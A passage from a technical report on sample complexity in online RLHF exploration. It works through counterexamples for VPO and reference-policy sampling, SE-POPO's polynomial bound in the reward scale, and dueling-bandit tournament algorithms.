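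With probability 4/9, both responses in round 1 are poor. Comparing them gives some information about the gap between their rewards but none about the good response. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on the good response's reward relative to the other two, so the bonus alone determines the estimate of that relative reward, however small α is.

For simplicity, we assume that the calibration policy always gives the good response, and we leave out the KL penalty. The bonus is then the highest reward minus the good response's reward. It reaches its maximum of r_max when the good response has reward 0 and a poor one has reward r_max. The next policy is the best one for these estimated rewards, and it gives the good response with probability at most exp(−r_max/β).

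Round 2 therefore almost certainly compares poor responses again. They are equally good, so each is equally likely to win, and the update again puts the good response at the bottom. In ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds the learner makes exp(r_max/β) draws, each with a chance of at most exp(−r_max/β) of producing the good response. The probability that none of them produces it is about 1/e or more, and multiplying by the 4/9 from round 1 gives the 16%. For small β the learner loses nearly a full unit of reward in each of these rounds.

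Any bonus breaks the tie against the untried response here, whereas in the online DPO example it would have broken the tie in that response's favour. Li and Yan attribute the failure to a mismatch between the bonus and the data. The bonus favours responses whose advantage over the calibration policy is uncertain, but VPO then compares these responses with one another, which does not reduce that uncertainty.

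In this result, r_max is the cap on the candidate rewards, while the true rewards differ by only 1. With β = 1, the proven minimum wait is about 10 rounds if the cap is 3 and about 11,000 if it is 10. With β = 0.02, it is about 7 × 10^216 rounds if the cap is 10, and still about 2.6 × 10^21 if the learner knows the true range and sets the cap to 1. Setting the cap too high as a precaution can therefore increase the wait exponentially, even when preferences are mild.

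Small changes to the setup would avoid this failure. Ten comparisons from the uniform reference policy before training would cut the chance of never seeing the good response to (4/9)^10, or about 0.03%. Alternatively, if the calibration policy gave only the two poor responses, the bonus would favour a high reward for the good one, and the learner would soon try it. The construction makes VPO fail in the odd case where the calibration policy is good, so it is a weaker warning for practice than it might appear from its numbers. Still, it shows that no sharper analysis could remove the exponential dependence on terms such as r_max/β for VPO with an arbitrary calibration policy. Li and Yan list this dependence among the drawbacks of earlier guarantees.

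The example also supports Xie and colleagues' warning against drawing both responses from the current policy, because the example's uniform reference policy covers every response.

### A fixed reference policy as the opponent

An obvious fix is to draw the second response from the calibration policy, so that the comparisons measure the same differences as the bonus. Li and Yan observe that XPO and SELM in effect do this, using the reference policy both as the calibration policy and to draw the second response. The fix works on Example 1 because the uniform reference policy draws the good response in a third of the rounds, and in those rounds the good response beats a poor one 73% of the time.

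Example 2 shows what happens when the reference policy is bad. It is a close relative of the earlier example with rewards 0, 9 and 10:

- The best response has reward r_max.
- The runner-up has reward r_max − 2.
- The bad response has reward 0.

The reference policy gives the best response and the runner-up with probability 1/m each, and the bad response the rest of the time. When m is large, the reference policy rarely gives the responses people strongly prefer. Li and Yan write κ for m, but this report already uses κ for the inverse slope of the sigmoid.

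Proposition 2 requires m ≥ 4, β ≤ 1 and m ≤ exp(r_max/β). The last condition ensures that the reward for good responses outweighs their KL penalty. Under these conditions, for any initial policy and any α > 0, there is a probability of at least 1/64 that every policy from round 2 to round min{m, ½ · exp(r_max)} falls short of the best policy by at least 0.01.

With r_max = 10 and m = 11,000, both limits are about 11,000 rounds. In round 1 the reference policy almost certainly supplies the bad response. If the learner's response is one of the good ones, it almost certainly wins. After a run of such wins, the likelihood is highest when the winners have the largest possible reward, and the bonus favours the same estimate, so the estimated rewards of both good responses reach r_max. Since the two responses also have equal probability under the reference policy, the learner gives each about half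 the time. The next round produces another win over the bad response, and the estimates do not change.

Li and Yan's bonus averages over the reference policy, while XPO's sums over the responses it has drawn from that policy. The trap is the same for XPO as long as all of those responses were the bad one. The bonus then pushes down the probability of the bad response, which is lowest when both good responses have reward r_max.

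The deadlock can end in two ways. The reference policy may supply a good response, which happens with probability 2/m per round and allows a direct comparison, or the bad response may win. The bad response beats the best response about once in 22,000 attempts and the runner-up about once in 3,000, so an upset usually counts, correctly, against the runner-up.

Over 11,000 rounds, the learner can expect about two good responses from the reference policy and about two upsets. The chance of seeing neither is about 1.7%, or 1 in 60. Li and Yan's proof uses a gap of r_max − 1 to compute the chance of no upset, but the gap in the example is r_max − 2. With the correct gap, the chance of seeing neither is still slightly above their 1/64 when rewards are large.

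The failure probability is as small as 1/64 only because the claim covers such a long period. Over the first 1,100 rounds, a tenth of the period, the learner stays stuck with probability about two thirds. The guaranteed loss of 0.01 is also conservative, since a learner that gives the runner-up half the time loses about one unit per round when β is small.

In Example 2, nearly every pair has a very large reward gap. Chen and colleagues trace the factor exp(R_max) in earlier proofs to this worst case. Changing α doesn't help, because the bonus and the data both lead to the same wrong estimate.

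The two refinements described earlier reduce XPO's guarantee to about e^(R_max) comparisons. Sharper proofs cannot lower the exponent further, because Proposition 2 rules out a coefficient below 1 on R_max for a learner that always draws its second response from the reference policy.

The exponential wait requires both large rewards and a poor reference policy. If the reference policy gave each good response 1% of the time, m would be 100, and Proposition 2 would guarantee only 100 bad rounds at any reward scale. Hard questions that the reference policy answers correctly once in several thousand attempts are closer to the construction. Raising m beyond ½ · exp(r_max) does not lengthen the proven wait. This is consistent with XPO's upper bound, which does not depend on the reference policy's coverage.

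### Telling the three exponentials apart

| Method | Second response comes from | Rounds without improvement | Same, at β = 0.02 and r_max = 10 | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | Current policy | ½ · exp(1/(8β)) | 260 | The learner never draws the better response |
| VPO | Current policy | ½ · exp(r_max/β) | 7 × 10^216 | The learner never compares the good response with a poor one |
| XPO's sampling rule | Reference policy | min{m, ½ · exp(r_max)} | 11,000, if m is at least that large | The outcome of nearly every comparison is certain in advance |

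The formulas look alike, and at β = 1 the two that contain r_max can give the same number, but richer feedback would affect the two examples differently. If annotators reported how much better the winner was, instead of only which response won, a few rounds would be enough in Example 2, because the learner would see a gap of r_max for the best response and r_max − 2 for the runner-up. VPO would remain stuck on Example 1, because even an exact measurement of the gap between two poor responses does not involve the good one.

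Now suppose annotators gave each response an absolute score. The learner in Example 1 would see that the poor responses are worth 0 and that the good one might be worth anything up to r_max, so an optimistic learner would try it. Online DPO would still have to draw the good response by chance, since no form of feedback helps with a response that it never draws. Any learner that doesn't explore would have the same problem in a bandit with visible rewards.

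Only the exponential in Example 2 comes from the flat part of the sigmoid, where κ is large. In the other two examples, no true reward gap exceeds 1, so κ is at most 5.1. A method can also avoid one exponential and still have another, as XPO does.

These differences call for different remedies. A bonus that leads the learner to untried responses fixes the online DPO example. VPO needs comparisons that match its bonus. In Example 2, the learner needs an opponent good enough to win sometimes, which neither a stronger bonus nor better coverage of the learner's own responses provides.

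### Which methods the constructions cover

Each proposition concerns one way of choosing pairs, and a different existing method solves each example quickly. XPO solves both Example 1 and the problem on which online DPO fails. VPO gets stuck in Example 1 because it draws both responses from the current policy, but the same sampling works well in Example 2. Once the policy gives the best response and the runner-up half the time each, half of its pairs compare the two directly. The best response wins 88% of those comparisons at any reward scale, so a handful of them are enough to identify it.

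None of the three problems is therefore hard in itself. The proofs here follow one algorithm's updates and show that it collects the wrong data, so they do not apply to a learner that collects other data, including one that alternates between the two sampling rules. A lower bound for every algorithm would have to show that no choice of pairs helps.

Proposition 2 does not cover even XPO completely. It does not apply to the variant that draws the second response from a mixture of all the policies so far. In Example 2, the learner starts giving both good responses almost immediately, so that mixture would soon contain both, and they would be compared directly. Proposition 2 also does not cover the variant that Xie and colleagues use in their experiments with language models, which draws both responses from the current policy.

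Li and Yan conclude from Example 2 that the policy used for calibration and comparison should change as the learner improves, and they build their algorithm on that idea. They read Proposition 2 as showing that the regret of a fixed reference policy grows at least in proportion to m. Their algorithm's guarantee grows with m only as m^β, which is about 1.2 at β = 0.02 and m = 11,000.

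## A polynomial guarantee from an improving comparison policy

In February 2025, seven months before Li and Yan published their examples, Chen and colleagues introduced Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization (SE-POPO), an algorithm built around a changing comparison policy. They present it as the first online RLHF algorithm whose sample complexity grows polynomially with R_max, and so as a positive answer to the open question from Xie and colleagues.

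SE-POPO repeatedly runs an inner routine called POPO, which learns a policy that beats a fixed comparison policy almost as often as the best policy would. After each run, the outer loop makes POPO's output the next comparison policy. A single run against a weak reference policy would not be enough, because in the earlier example with rewards 0, 9 and 10, the response worth 9 beats the response worth 0 almost as often as the response worth 10 does.

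### POPO: learning to beat a fixed opponent

In each round, POPO draws one response from the current policy and one from the comparison policy. It then picks the candidate reward function r that maximises

log-likelihood of the comparisons + α · G(r),

where G(r) is the win rate against the comparison policy that r predicts for its own best policy. XPO and VPO have a reward in place of this win rate. The difference matters when a response already looks far better than its opponent. Raising its estimated advantage from 10 to 20 adds 10 to a reward bonus, but adds less than 0.005 percentage points to a win-rate bonus.

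As in DPO, the policy's own log-ratios can replace the reward. The learner then chooses the policy π that maximises

−(DPO loss) + α · E[ σ( β log [π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] − β log [π(y' | x)/π_ref(y' | x)] ) ],

where y comes from π and y' from the comparison policy. The expectation is the bonus. After T rounds, POPO returns a uniform mixture of the policies it has produced.

Theorem 4.4 bounds the win-rate regret of POPO. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most of order

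√( d · T · log(T/d) · log(N/δ) ) + β · T · C_KL.

Here N is the number of candidate reward functions, d is the dimension of a linear model of the win probabilities, and C_KL is the average KL divergence of the best policy from the reference policy. R_max does not appear explicitly, but d could depend on it.

The proof obtains this guarantee by never converting win probabilities into rewards. Because the learner maximises likelihood plus bonus, its predicted win rate can fall below the best policy's true win rate only if its estimate fits the data better than the true reward function does. The likelihood argument limits that advantage in fit to 2 · log(N/δ) minus half the estimate's summed squared errors in win probability on past pairs. The learner may also overestimate its own win rate. Under the linear model, the total overestimate across T rounds is at most about √(d · S), where S is the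 sum of those squared errors over all rounds. A larger S permits more overestimation but also makes the estimates fit the data worse, and the right α balances the two effects. The KL term accounts for the learner aiming at the best KL-regularized policy rather than the one with the highest reward.

The balance requires α = 2√( T · log(N/δ) / (d · log(T/d)) ). For 10,000 rounds, d = 10, a million candidates and δ = 0.01, this is about 100, so one extra percentage point of predicted win rate counts as much as about one unit of log-likelihood. The February 2025 text prints the reciprocal of this α, which would not give the stated bound in the last step of the proof. The theorem follows with the corrected value. Unlike XPO's weight, this α does not depend on the reward scale, so the bonus remains substantial when preferences are decisive.

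### Converting a win-rate loss into a reward loss

Against an opponent worth 0, the reward lost by choosing the response worth 9 instead of 10 is about 13,000 times the win-rate loss. Lemma 4.1 identifies when such ratios cannot occur. Let y* be the best response to a prompt, y the learner's response and y' the opponent's. If y is at most 1 better than y', then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y') ].

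The condition implies that y beats y' at most 73.1% of the time, since σ(1) ≈ 0.731. Chen and colleagues round this up to 75%, and three cases then cover everything:

- **The best response beats y' more than 80% of the time.** The win-rate loss is then at least 5 percentage points. The reward loss can't exceed R_max, and 20 · R_max · 0.05 equals R_max.
- **The learner's response beats y' less than 45% of the time.** The best response wins at least half of its comparisons with y', so the win-rate loss is again at least 5 points and the same calculation applies.
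- **Neither holds.** Both responses then have rewards between 0.5 below and 1.5 above that of y'. The sigmoid's slope is at least 0.149 throughout this range, so the reward loss is at most 6.7 times the win-rate loss. This is less than 20 · R_max because the paper assumes R_max ≥ 1.

The lemma avoids the exponential because a response that barely beats its opponent is on the steep part of the sigmoid, where a clearly better response would win noticeably more often. If the learner's response already has a much higher reward than its opponent, the lemma gives no bound, and the ratio can be of order e^(R_max). The factor of 20 is loose. At R_max = 10, the lemma allows a ratio of 200, but the largest ratio possible under its condition is about 33.

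### Why each pass gains a constant amount

The lemma would solve the problem if the comparison policy were always within one unit of reward of the best response, because no response could be more than one unit better than the comparison policy's. But the reference policy may be R_max units below the best response. By this analysis, improving it to within one unit in a single run of POPO would still take exponentially many comparisons, so SE-POPO improves it in steps.

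Suppose the comparison policy's response to a prompt is at most g units below the best, with g at least 2. If POPO's new response is still more than g − 1 units below the best, it is less than 1 unit better than the comparison response and more than 1 unit worse than the best. Its win rate against the comparison response is then at least about 15 percentage points lower than the best response's. The difference is smallest when the comparison, new and best responses are worth 0, 1 and 2, because the new response then wins 73.1% of the time and the best wins 88.1%.

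If POPO's average win-rate loss is η, at most a fraction η/0.15 of its responses can therefore fail to gain one unit. The others move at least one unit closer to the best or end up within one unit of it. The gain does not depend on R_max and requires only a rough estimate of win rates, which need not distinguish a response 5 units above a weak opponent from one 10 units above it.

This argument requires the comparison policy to stay fixed during a pass. POPO's theorem uses errors on past pairs to limit errors on new ones, and both must involve the same comparison policy. Chen and colleagues therefore update that policy only between passes. Each pass starts again from the reference policy and uses only its own comparisons.

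### The loop on a concrete example

If the only rewards are 0, 9 and 10, SE-POPO needs two informative passes. The first pass compares responses against the one worth 0 and may return any mixture of the responses worth 9 and 10. The response worth 10 beats any such mixture 23 percentage points more often than the response worth 9 does, so a few comparisons in the second pass can distinguish them.

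Adding responses worth 1, 2, ..., 8 makes the climb longer. For simplicity, suppose each pass returns only the worst response whose win rate is within 14 percentage points of the best response's.

| Pass | Opponent's reward | Win rate of the response worth 10 | Worst response the pass may return | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.995% | 2 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 99.97% | 4 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 99.75% | 6 | 88.1% |
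| 4 | 6 | 98.2% | 8 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 8 | 88.1% | 10 | 88.1% |

In the last pass, the response worth 9 wins 73.1% of the time, 15 percentage points less often than the best response, so it no longer qualifies. Even a learner that compared all 11 responses with the opponent 100 times per pass would need only 5,500 comparisons in total, with standard errors of at most 5 percentage points. Comparing the top two responses indirectly, by comparing each with the worst response, took about 28,000 comparisons for each.

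The advantage grows quickly with the reward scale. With rewards from 0 to 20 in steps of one, the same procedure takes ten passes and 21,000 comparisons, while the indirect method needs about 600 million for each of the top two responses. The intermediate responses only slow SE-POPO down here, because without them the loop would skip the rewards in between, as it does when the rewards are 0, 9 and 10.

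### From the loop to Theorem 4.5

SE-POPO runs POPO R_max times, rounded up. All but the last run improve the comparison policy until it is usually within one unit of the best. In the last run, Lemma 4.1 turns the win-rate loss into a reward loss. On the small fraction of prompts where the comparison policy is still too weak, the proof bounds the learner's loss by the full R_max.

In their proof, Chen and colleagues use Lemma 4.1 to limit the failures in every pass, which gives a failure probability of order R_max · η per pass. Summed over R_max passes, it is of order R_max² · η, and multiplying by the possible loss of R_max gives a total reward loss of order R_max³ · η. Theorem 4.4 makes η about √(d · log(N/δ)/T), up to a logarithm and the KL term. Each pass therefore needs a T of order R_max⁶ · d · log(N/δ)/ε² to reach an accuracy of ε. Multiplying by the number of passes gives Theorem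 4.5, a sample complexity of order

d · R_max⁷ · log(N/δ) / ε²,

up to further logarithms.

Chen and colleagues prove this seventh power in the February 2025 version of their paper, but an online summary gives the eighth power. They posted a third version in September 2025, so the stated exponent may differ between versions. At R_max = 10, the extra power adds another factor of 10.

A small change to the proof lowers the exponent of R_max to 5. In every pass but the last, the proof uses the 15-point minimum loss derived above instead of the lemma. The failure probability per pass is then at most η/0.15, with no factor of R_max. Over all the passes, the failure probability is of order R_max · η, so the total reward loss is of order R_max² · η. Each pass needs a T proportional to R_max⁴, and the whole algorithm needs R_max⁵ · d · log(N/δ)/ε² comparisons, again up to logarithms. The only change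 to the algorithm is a smaller T.

### Polynomial and exponential bounds in numbers

The next table compares the reward-scale factors. The e^(4R_max) column omits the polynomial factor in XPO's published guarantee. The e^(R_max) column corresponds to that guarantee after the two refinements described earlier.

| R_max | R_max⁷ | R_max⁵ | e^(R_max) | e^(4R_max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 55 |
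| 5 | 78,000 | 3,100 | 150 | 4.9 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 10^7 | 10^5 | 22,000 | 2.4 × 10^17 |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10^9 | 3.2 × 10^6 | 4.9 × 10^8 | 5.5 × 10^34 |
| 30 | 2.2 × 10^10 | 2.4 × 10^7 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 1.3 × 10^52 |

R_max⁷ is smaller than e^(4R_max) at every reward scale, and at R_max = 10 it is more than 10 billion times smaller. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, says that SE-POPO's sample complexity dominates that of existing exploration algorithms. This claim is correct for the dependence on the reward scale when the comparison is with XPO's published bound.

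The comparison with e^(R_max) is less favorable, because R_max⁷ is larger from R_max ≈ 1.2 to R_max ≈ 21.5. At 21.5, the worst response beats the best about once in two billion comparisons. The upper limit of that range would be about 26.1 with the eighth power, and it is about 12.7 with the fifth, where the worst response beats the best about once in 330,000 comparisons.

These crossings come from comparing proven bounds, without accounting for constants or for the different ways of measuring the complexity of the candidate class, so they do not show that fixed-reference sampling is better when R_max is below 21.5. In the example with 11 responses, the loop already needs far fewer samples at R_max = 10.

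The theorem's bound is also far above a practical comparison budget. It is about 7 × 10^11 comparisons for R_max = 10, d = 10, ε = 1, a million candidates and δ = 0.01. This figure includes the constant of 20 from Lemma 4.1 but omits all other constants and the logarithm of T. The theorem does show that the exponential growth is avoidable in the setting it covers.

### Assumptions behind the guarantee

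The main theorem requires every candidate's win probabilities to be linear. For some known features φ with d coordinates, each candidate must have a parameter vector θ such that

P(y beats y' | x) = ⟨φ(x, y, y'), θ⟩.

This differs from the more common assumption of linear rewards. Under Bradley–Terry, linear rewards make the win probability a sigmoid of a linear function, which is generally not linear. A lookup table with one coordinate for each prompt and ordered pair of responses does make the win probability linear. Three responses to one prompt need at most nine coordinates, but for a language model the table would be far too large to help.

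An appendix removes the linearity assumption by replacing d with a preference-based generalized eluder coefficient, which plays the same role as the eluder dimension. This coefficient is the smallest d for which the learner's total overestimate of its win rates is at most √(d · S) + √(d · T), with S defined as before. Only the overestimation step of the proof changes, and the R_max⁷ dependence remains. An argument like the one for XPO shows that the coefficient is small when coverability is low, but for other classes the coefficient may grow exponentially with R_max.

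The coefficient resembles two earlier ones. Xie and colleagues use a sequential extrapolation coefficient in the most general version of XPO's guarantee. *Self-Exploring Language Models* uses a preference-based eluder coefficient to bound the regret of a theoretical version of SELM, with a sample complexity that grows like 1/ε². SELM therefore has a guarantee, contrary to what Xie and colleagues reported.

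The theorem also assumes realizability, with a policy class that consists of the KL-regularized optimum for each candidate reward function.

The condition on β is more restrictive. Theorem 4.5 requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T and C_KL to stay bounded. Otherwise, a term of order β · R_max³ · C_KL remains in the reward loss however many comparisons the learner collects. Suppose R_max = 10 and the reference policy gives the best response once in 11,000 attempts, so C_KL is about 9.3. Ignoring constants, the term is about 190 at β = 0.02, while the largest possible loss is 10. β would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the term down to 1.

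Much of this restriction probably comes from the proof. The best KL-regularized policy earns at most β · C_KL less reward than the best policy overall, and β · C_KL is only 0.19 in this example. The proof treats this loss as a win-rate loss, then multiplies it by the same powers of R_max as the learning error. Still, the theorem as stated measures reward without a KL penalty and lets β go to zero, so it does not cover training with a fixed KL weight. Unlike the bound for greedy sampling, this one has no exponential in 1/β, which helps.

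C_KL can also be large for long responses. If the best policy always gives the same 300-token answer, and the reference policy assigns probability 1/2 to each token in that answer, C_KL is about 208. It would be smaller if the best policy spread its probability over many equally good phrasings.

Finally, the learner must know R_max to set the number and length of the passes. If the true value is 10 and the learner runs only five passes, the argument shows only that most responses end up within five units of the best. Doubling the assumed R_max multiplies the prescribed number of comparisons by 2⁷ = 128, whereas it would square the exponential factor in a bound that had one. A learner could track the win rate of each new policy against the previous one. If it is close to 50% after an accurate run of POPO, Theorem 4.4 implies that even the best policy would not beat the previous one much more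 often. Stopping then could save passes, but Theorem 4.5 does not include such a rule, and the accuracy it prescribes for each pass still depends on R_max.

### A cheaper bonus

POPO's bonus takes a lot of computing time to optimise because it averages over responses from the policy being trained, so each gradient step needs fresh text from the latest version of the model. Annotators do not have to judge these extra responses. Chen and colleagues found generating them too slow for their setup. They also tried reweighting responses from the comparison policy, but the two policies can differ so much that the weights became unstable, and performance was very poor.

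Their solution is to drop the log-ratio of the learner's own response. The bonus becomes

α · E[ σ( −β log [π(y' | x)/π_ref(y' | x)] ) ],

with y' drawn from the comparison policy alone. The bonus now favours policies that give less probability to the comparison policy's responses, much as XPO's bonus does with reference responses. XPO's version keeps increasing steadily as log π(y' | x) falls, whereas the sigmoid levels off once the implied reward of y' is low enough.

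The dropped log-ratio is usually small. Let y be the response that a candidate reward function ranks highest. The candidate's KL-regularized policy gives y at least as much probability as the reference policy does, and at most 1, so β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) lies between 0 and β log(1/π_ref(y | x)). If the reference policy produces y once in 11,000 samples and β is 0.02, the upper limit is 0.19. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so dropping the term changes the predicted win rate of y by less than 5 percentage points.

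Lemma 4.7 shows that, for every candidate reward function, the original bonus and the one that takes less computation differ, before multiplication by α, by at most β/2 times the KL divergence between that candidate's highest-reward policy and the reference policy. Theorem 4.8 then gives POPO the same regret bound as before, except that C_KL becomes the largest such divergence over all candidates. Assuming this new constant is small is a stronger assumption, because a single wrong candidate that ranks an extremely rare response first makes it large, even if the true best response is common.

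The bonus that takes less compute preserves the guarantee only within the original two-part algorithm. The theorems do not cover the version Chen and colleagues use in their language-model experiments, which also draws both responses from the current policy, updates the reference policy at every iteration and fixes β at 0.1.

### Other kinds of feedback and interaction

Chen and colleagues treat a whole response as a single action and leave token-level decision processes and multi-turn conversations to future work. In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia proves regret bounds for reward models at both the response and token levels. The method is a min-max game between the policy and a reward model constrained to a confidence set built from the collected preferences. Whether the token-level bound implies sample-efficient exploration at large reward scales depends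 on how its constants grow with R_max.

Chen and colleagues also name preferences outside the Bradley–Terry model as an open problem. The loop relies on an ordering in which doing better against the current opponent also means getting closer to the best response. When preferences are cyclic, an algorithm that kept replacing its comparison policy with the best reply to it could cycle indefinitely. Wu and colleagues give guarantees for general preference models with a KL-regularized target, but their greedy method does not use a sequence of improving opponents.

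## Finite sets of responses

The proven bound on SE-POPO's sample complexity grows as a high power of R_max. Sample complexity need not grow with R_max if there is a single prompt and the learner can submit any pair from a list of A responses for comparison. In that setting, large reward gaps make the best response easier to find.

### When the better response always wins

Multiplying every reward by a large factor makes the better response win almost every comparison, and in the limit it always wins. The learner can then compare the best response so far once with each remaining response, keeping the winner each time. With A responses, this takes A − 1 comparisons, which is the minimum because every response except the best has to lose once before the learner can rule it out.

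The same procedure works when gaps are large but finite. If every pair of rewards differs by at least g, the worse response wins each comparison with probability below e^(−g). With 100 responses and g = 10, the response left after 99 comparisons is the best one with probability above 99.5%. But the results give very little information about the size of the gaps, since a gap of 10 and a gap of 50 would almost certainly produce the same 99 results.

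Finding the winner and measuring the gap therefore require very different numbers of comparisons. According to *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015), a learner that plays T rounds needs about log T / d(p, 1/2) comparisons to determine that one response is worse than another. Here p is the better response's win probability, and d(p, 1/2) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and a fair coin. As p approaches 1, d(p, 1/2) approaches log 2. The table sets T to one million.

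| Reward gap | Comparisons to dismiss the worse response | Comparisons to measure the gap to within one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11,000 | 4 |
| 1 | 125 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 22,000 |

A large R_max allows large gaps between rewards, but some gaps can still be small. If three responses have rewards 0, 9.9 and 10, the last two are as hard to tell apart as responses with rewards 0 and 0.1. The learner can avoid this difficulty by accepting a nearly optimal response.

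### A tournament with a scale-free guarantee

Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons*, give an algorithm called Knockout that does this. It returns a response that wins against the best one with probability at least 1/2 − η, for a tolerance η that the learner chooses. It works like a sports tournament:

1. Pair the remaining responses at random.
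2. Compare each pair until one response is clearly ahead or the budget for the pair runs out, and keep the one with more wins.
3. Repeat with the winners, using a stricter tolerance and a larger budget per pair, until one response is left.

The best response may lose to one that is almost as good, and such losses can add up over the rounds. Knockout therefore sets the tolerance in round i to about 0.26 · η / 2^(i/3), which sums to at most η. The larger budgets are affordable because each round has half as many pairs as the one before. With probability at least 1 − δ, Knockout succeeds after a number of comparisons of order

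(A/η²) · log(1/δ).

Falahatgar and colleagues infer from an earlier lower bound that this is optimal up to a constant factor.

Their theorem covers any preferences that satisfy two conditions whenever i is better than j and j is better than k. Under strong stochastic transitivity, i beats k at least as often as i beats j, and at least as often as j beats k. Under the stochastic triangle inequality, i's probability of beating k exceeds 1/2 by at most the sum of the corresponding excesses for i against j and j against k.

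Bradley–Terry preferences satisfy both conditions at every reward scale. The first holds because a larger reward gap means a higher win probability. The second holds because the sigmoid gets flatter as the gap grows, so two gaps combined raise the win probability by less than the sum of the increases from each gap alone. The flat part of the sigmoid causes the exponential factor in XPO's analysis, but it causes no problem here.

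Large gaps also shorten individual matches. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first-round budget is about 7,000 comparisons per pair, but the stopping rule ends a match after 25 comparisons if one response wins them all.

The Bradley–Terry model converts this guarantee into one about reward. If the best response beats the returned one with probability at most 1/2 + η, their reward gap is at most

log[(1/2 + η) / (1/2 − η)],

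which is about 4η for small η and still below 4.4η at η = 1/4. To get within ε of the best reward, for any ε up to 1, the learner can set η = ε/4.4. The number of comparisons is then of order A/ε² for a fixed δ. For 16 responses, ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the budgets add up to about 36,000 comparisons, whether R_max is 1 or 1,000.

Knockout does not take R_max as an input, and its guarantee holds even if some responses always lose. For a finite list, the number of comparisons therefore doesn't grow with the reward scale, and the learner doesn't need to know the scale or assume that it is finite. The earlier example with a gamble does not contradict this, because the learner there could not choose the best outcome directly.

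### Why regret still depends on the scale

Sample complexity is the number of comparisons the learner needs, while regret also depends on which responses it compares. Suppose one of the A responses has reward R_max and the rest have reward 0. The learner cannot recognise the good response before drawing it, and it can try at most two new responses per round. On average, the search takes at least about A/4 rounds, each adding R_max to the regret, so the regret is at least about A · R_max/4.

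The same holds for what Ben Yahmed and colleagues call weak regret. It counts only the better response in each pair, but both responses are worth 0 during this search.

For long runs, it matters whether R_max also multiplies the part of the regret that grows with T. In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) run two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm, each of which picks one response per round. At any reward scale, a copy's loss is 1 if its response loses and 0 if it wins, so the usual bandit guarantee applies. The expected regret in win probability against the best response, averaged over the two responses, is at most 4√(AT) + 1.

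If a response's reward is g below the best, its probability of beating the best response is σ(g) − 1/2 below one half, and g is at most (4 + 2g) times that shortfall. The average reward regret is therefore at most (4 + 2R_max) · (4√(AT) + 1). This bound is polynomial in R_max, with no penalty for departing from a reference policy.

The factor of R_max on √T is also avoidable. Saha and Gaillard analyse a second algorithm, RR-DB, which cycles through all pairs of remaining responses and drops a response once another has clearly beaten it. Its win-probability regret is at most 2A√(T · log(AT/δ)) once T is at least A². We can split the responses at a win-probability shortfall of 1/4:

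- **Shortfall of at least 1/4.** RR-DB drops such a response after at most about 64 · log(AT/δ) comparisons with the best one. Because it compares all pairs equally often, these responses cost at most order A² · R_max · log(AT/δ) in total.
- **Shortfall below 1/4.** The reward loss is at most 4.4 times the win-probability loss, so these responses cost at most order A√(T · log(AT/δ)).

Apart from logarithms, R_max now appears only in a start-up term, which can still be large. At A = 10 and R_max = 10, the first algorithm has the smaller bound for a million rounds, even though R_max multiplies its √T term.

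### Prompts that appear only once

A tournament needs many comparisons among responses to the same prompt. With a thousand recurring prompts, the learner can run a separate tournament for each, using a thousand times as many comparisons. But if each prompt appears only once, the learner gets only one bit of feedback about it. It can then improve only by assuming that preferences on one prompt are informative about preferences on another, which requires a class of reward functions or policies.

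If a language model has just two plausible choices for each of 300 tokens, A is about 2 × 10^90. Even one comparison per response would be impossible, and Knockout cannot use similarities between responses.

### Comparing consecutive policies

A tournament also ignores the KL penalty. With β above zero, the best policy mixes responses in proportions that depend on the sizes of the reward gaps, so knowing which response is best isn't enough. Li and Yan designed their algorithm for this objective. Each round has three steps:

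1. Draw one response from the previous policy π_(t−1) and one from the current policy π_t, and have an annotator compare them.
2. Among reward functions r with values between 0 and r_max, pick the one that maximises the log-likelihood plus α_t · (highest J under r − average of r under π_t).
3. Use the best KL-regularized policy for that r as π_(t+1).

The bonus in step 2 is the improvement over the current policy that would be possible if r were correct. The next round compares a response from π_t with one from π_(t+1), which tests that improvement directly.

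The example on which VPO fails, with one good response and two poor ones, shows the difference. Suppose the current policy gives only the poor responses, and the learner has never seen the good one. The bonus is largest for the estimate that assigns reward r_max to the good response and 0 to the poor ones. The next policy therefore gives the good response, and the learner compares it with a poor one. The good response wins 73% of the time. In VPO, the bonus favoured the opposite estimate because the calibration policy was fixed.

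### How the proof avoids the exponential

Theorem 1 applies to one prompt and A responses. For β = 0, Li and Yan set α_t to about A · log T + √(t/(A · r_max)) and obtain regret of order

(A^1.5 · r_max^1.5 + A² · r_max) · √T,

up to logarithms, with high probability.

The proof uses optimism to bound each round's regret by two terms. The first is how much the estimated reward's log-likelihood exceeds the true reward's, divided by α_t. The second is how much the estimate overstates the gain from π_(t−1) to π_t. On average, this overstatement equals the error in the estimated reward gap between the two responses drawn in that round, so only errors on pairs that the learner compares contribute to the bound.

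For a pair of responses with true reward gap g, the proof bounds the total error in two ways and takes the smaller bound. The first bound, which comes from learning the gap from data, includes a factor of e^g because the squared error in the gap is at most 64 · r_max · e^g times the KL divergence between the true and predicted outcome distributions of a comparison.

The second bound, which has no factor of e^g, uses the fact that the policy stops producing the worse response. When the gap is large, a rough estimate of it is enough for this, and when β = 0 the policy drops a response as soon as another has a higher estimated reward. The learner then no longer compares the pair, so the remaining error in its estimate of the gap causes no further regret.

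The new contribution of Li and Yan's theorem is the case with a KL penalty. They say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first online RLHF algorithm with regret polynomial in all model parameters, but without the penalty (β = 0), a 2022 result of Saha and Gaillard already implies a smaller polynomial bound. With A = 10, r_max = 10 and a million rounds, that result bounds expected regret by at most about 304,000, out of a possible 10 million. Li and Yan's expression comes to about 2 million before its unspecified constant and logarithms are included.

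### A slower rate when β is above zero

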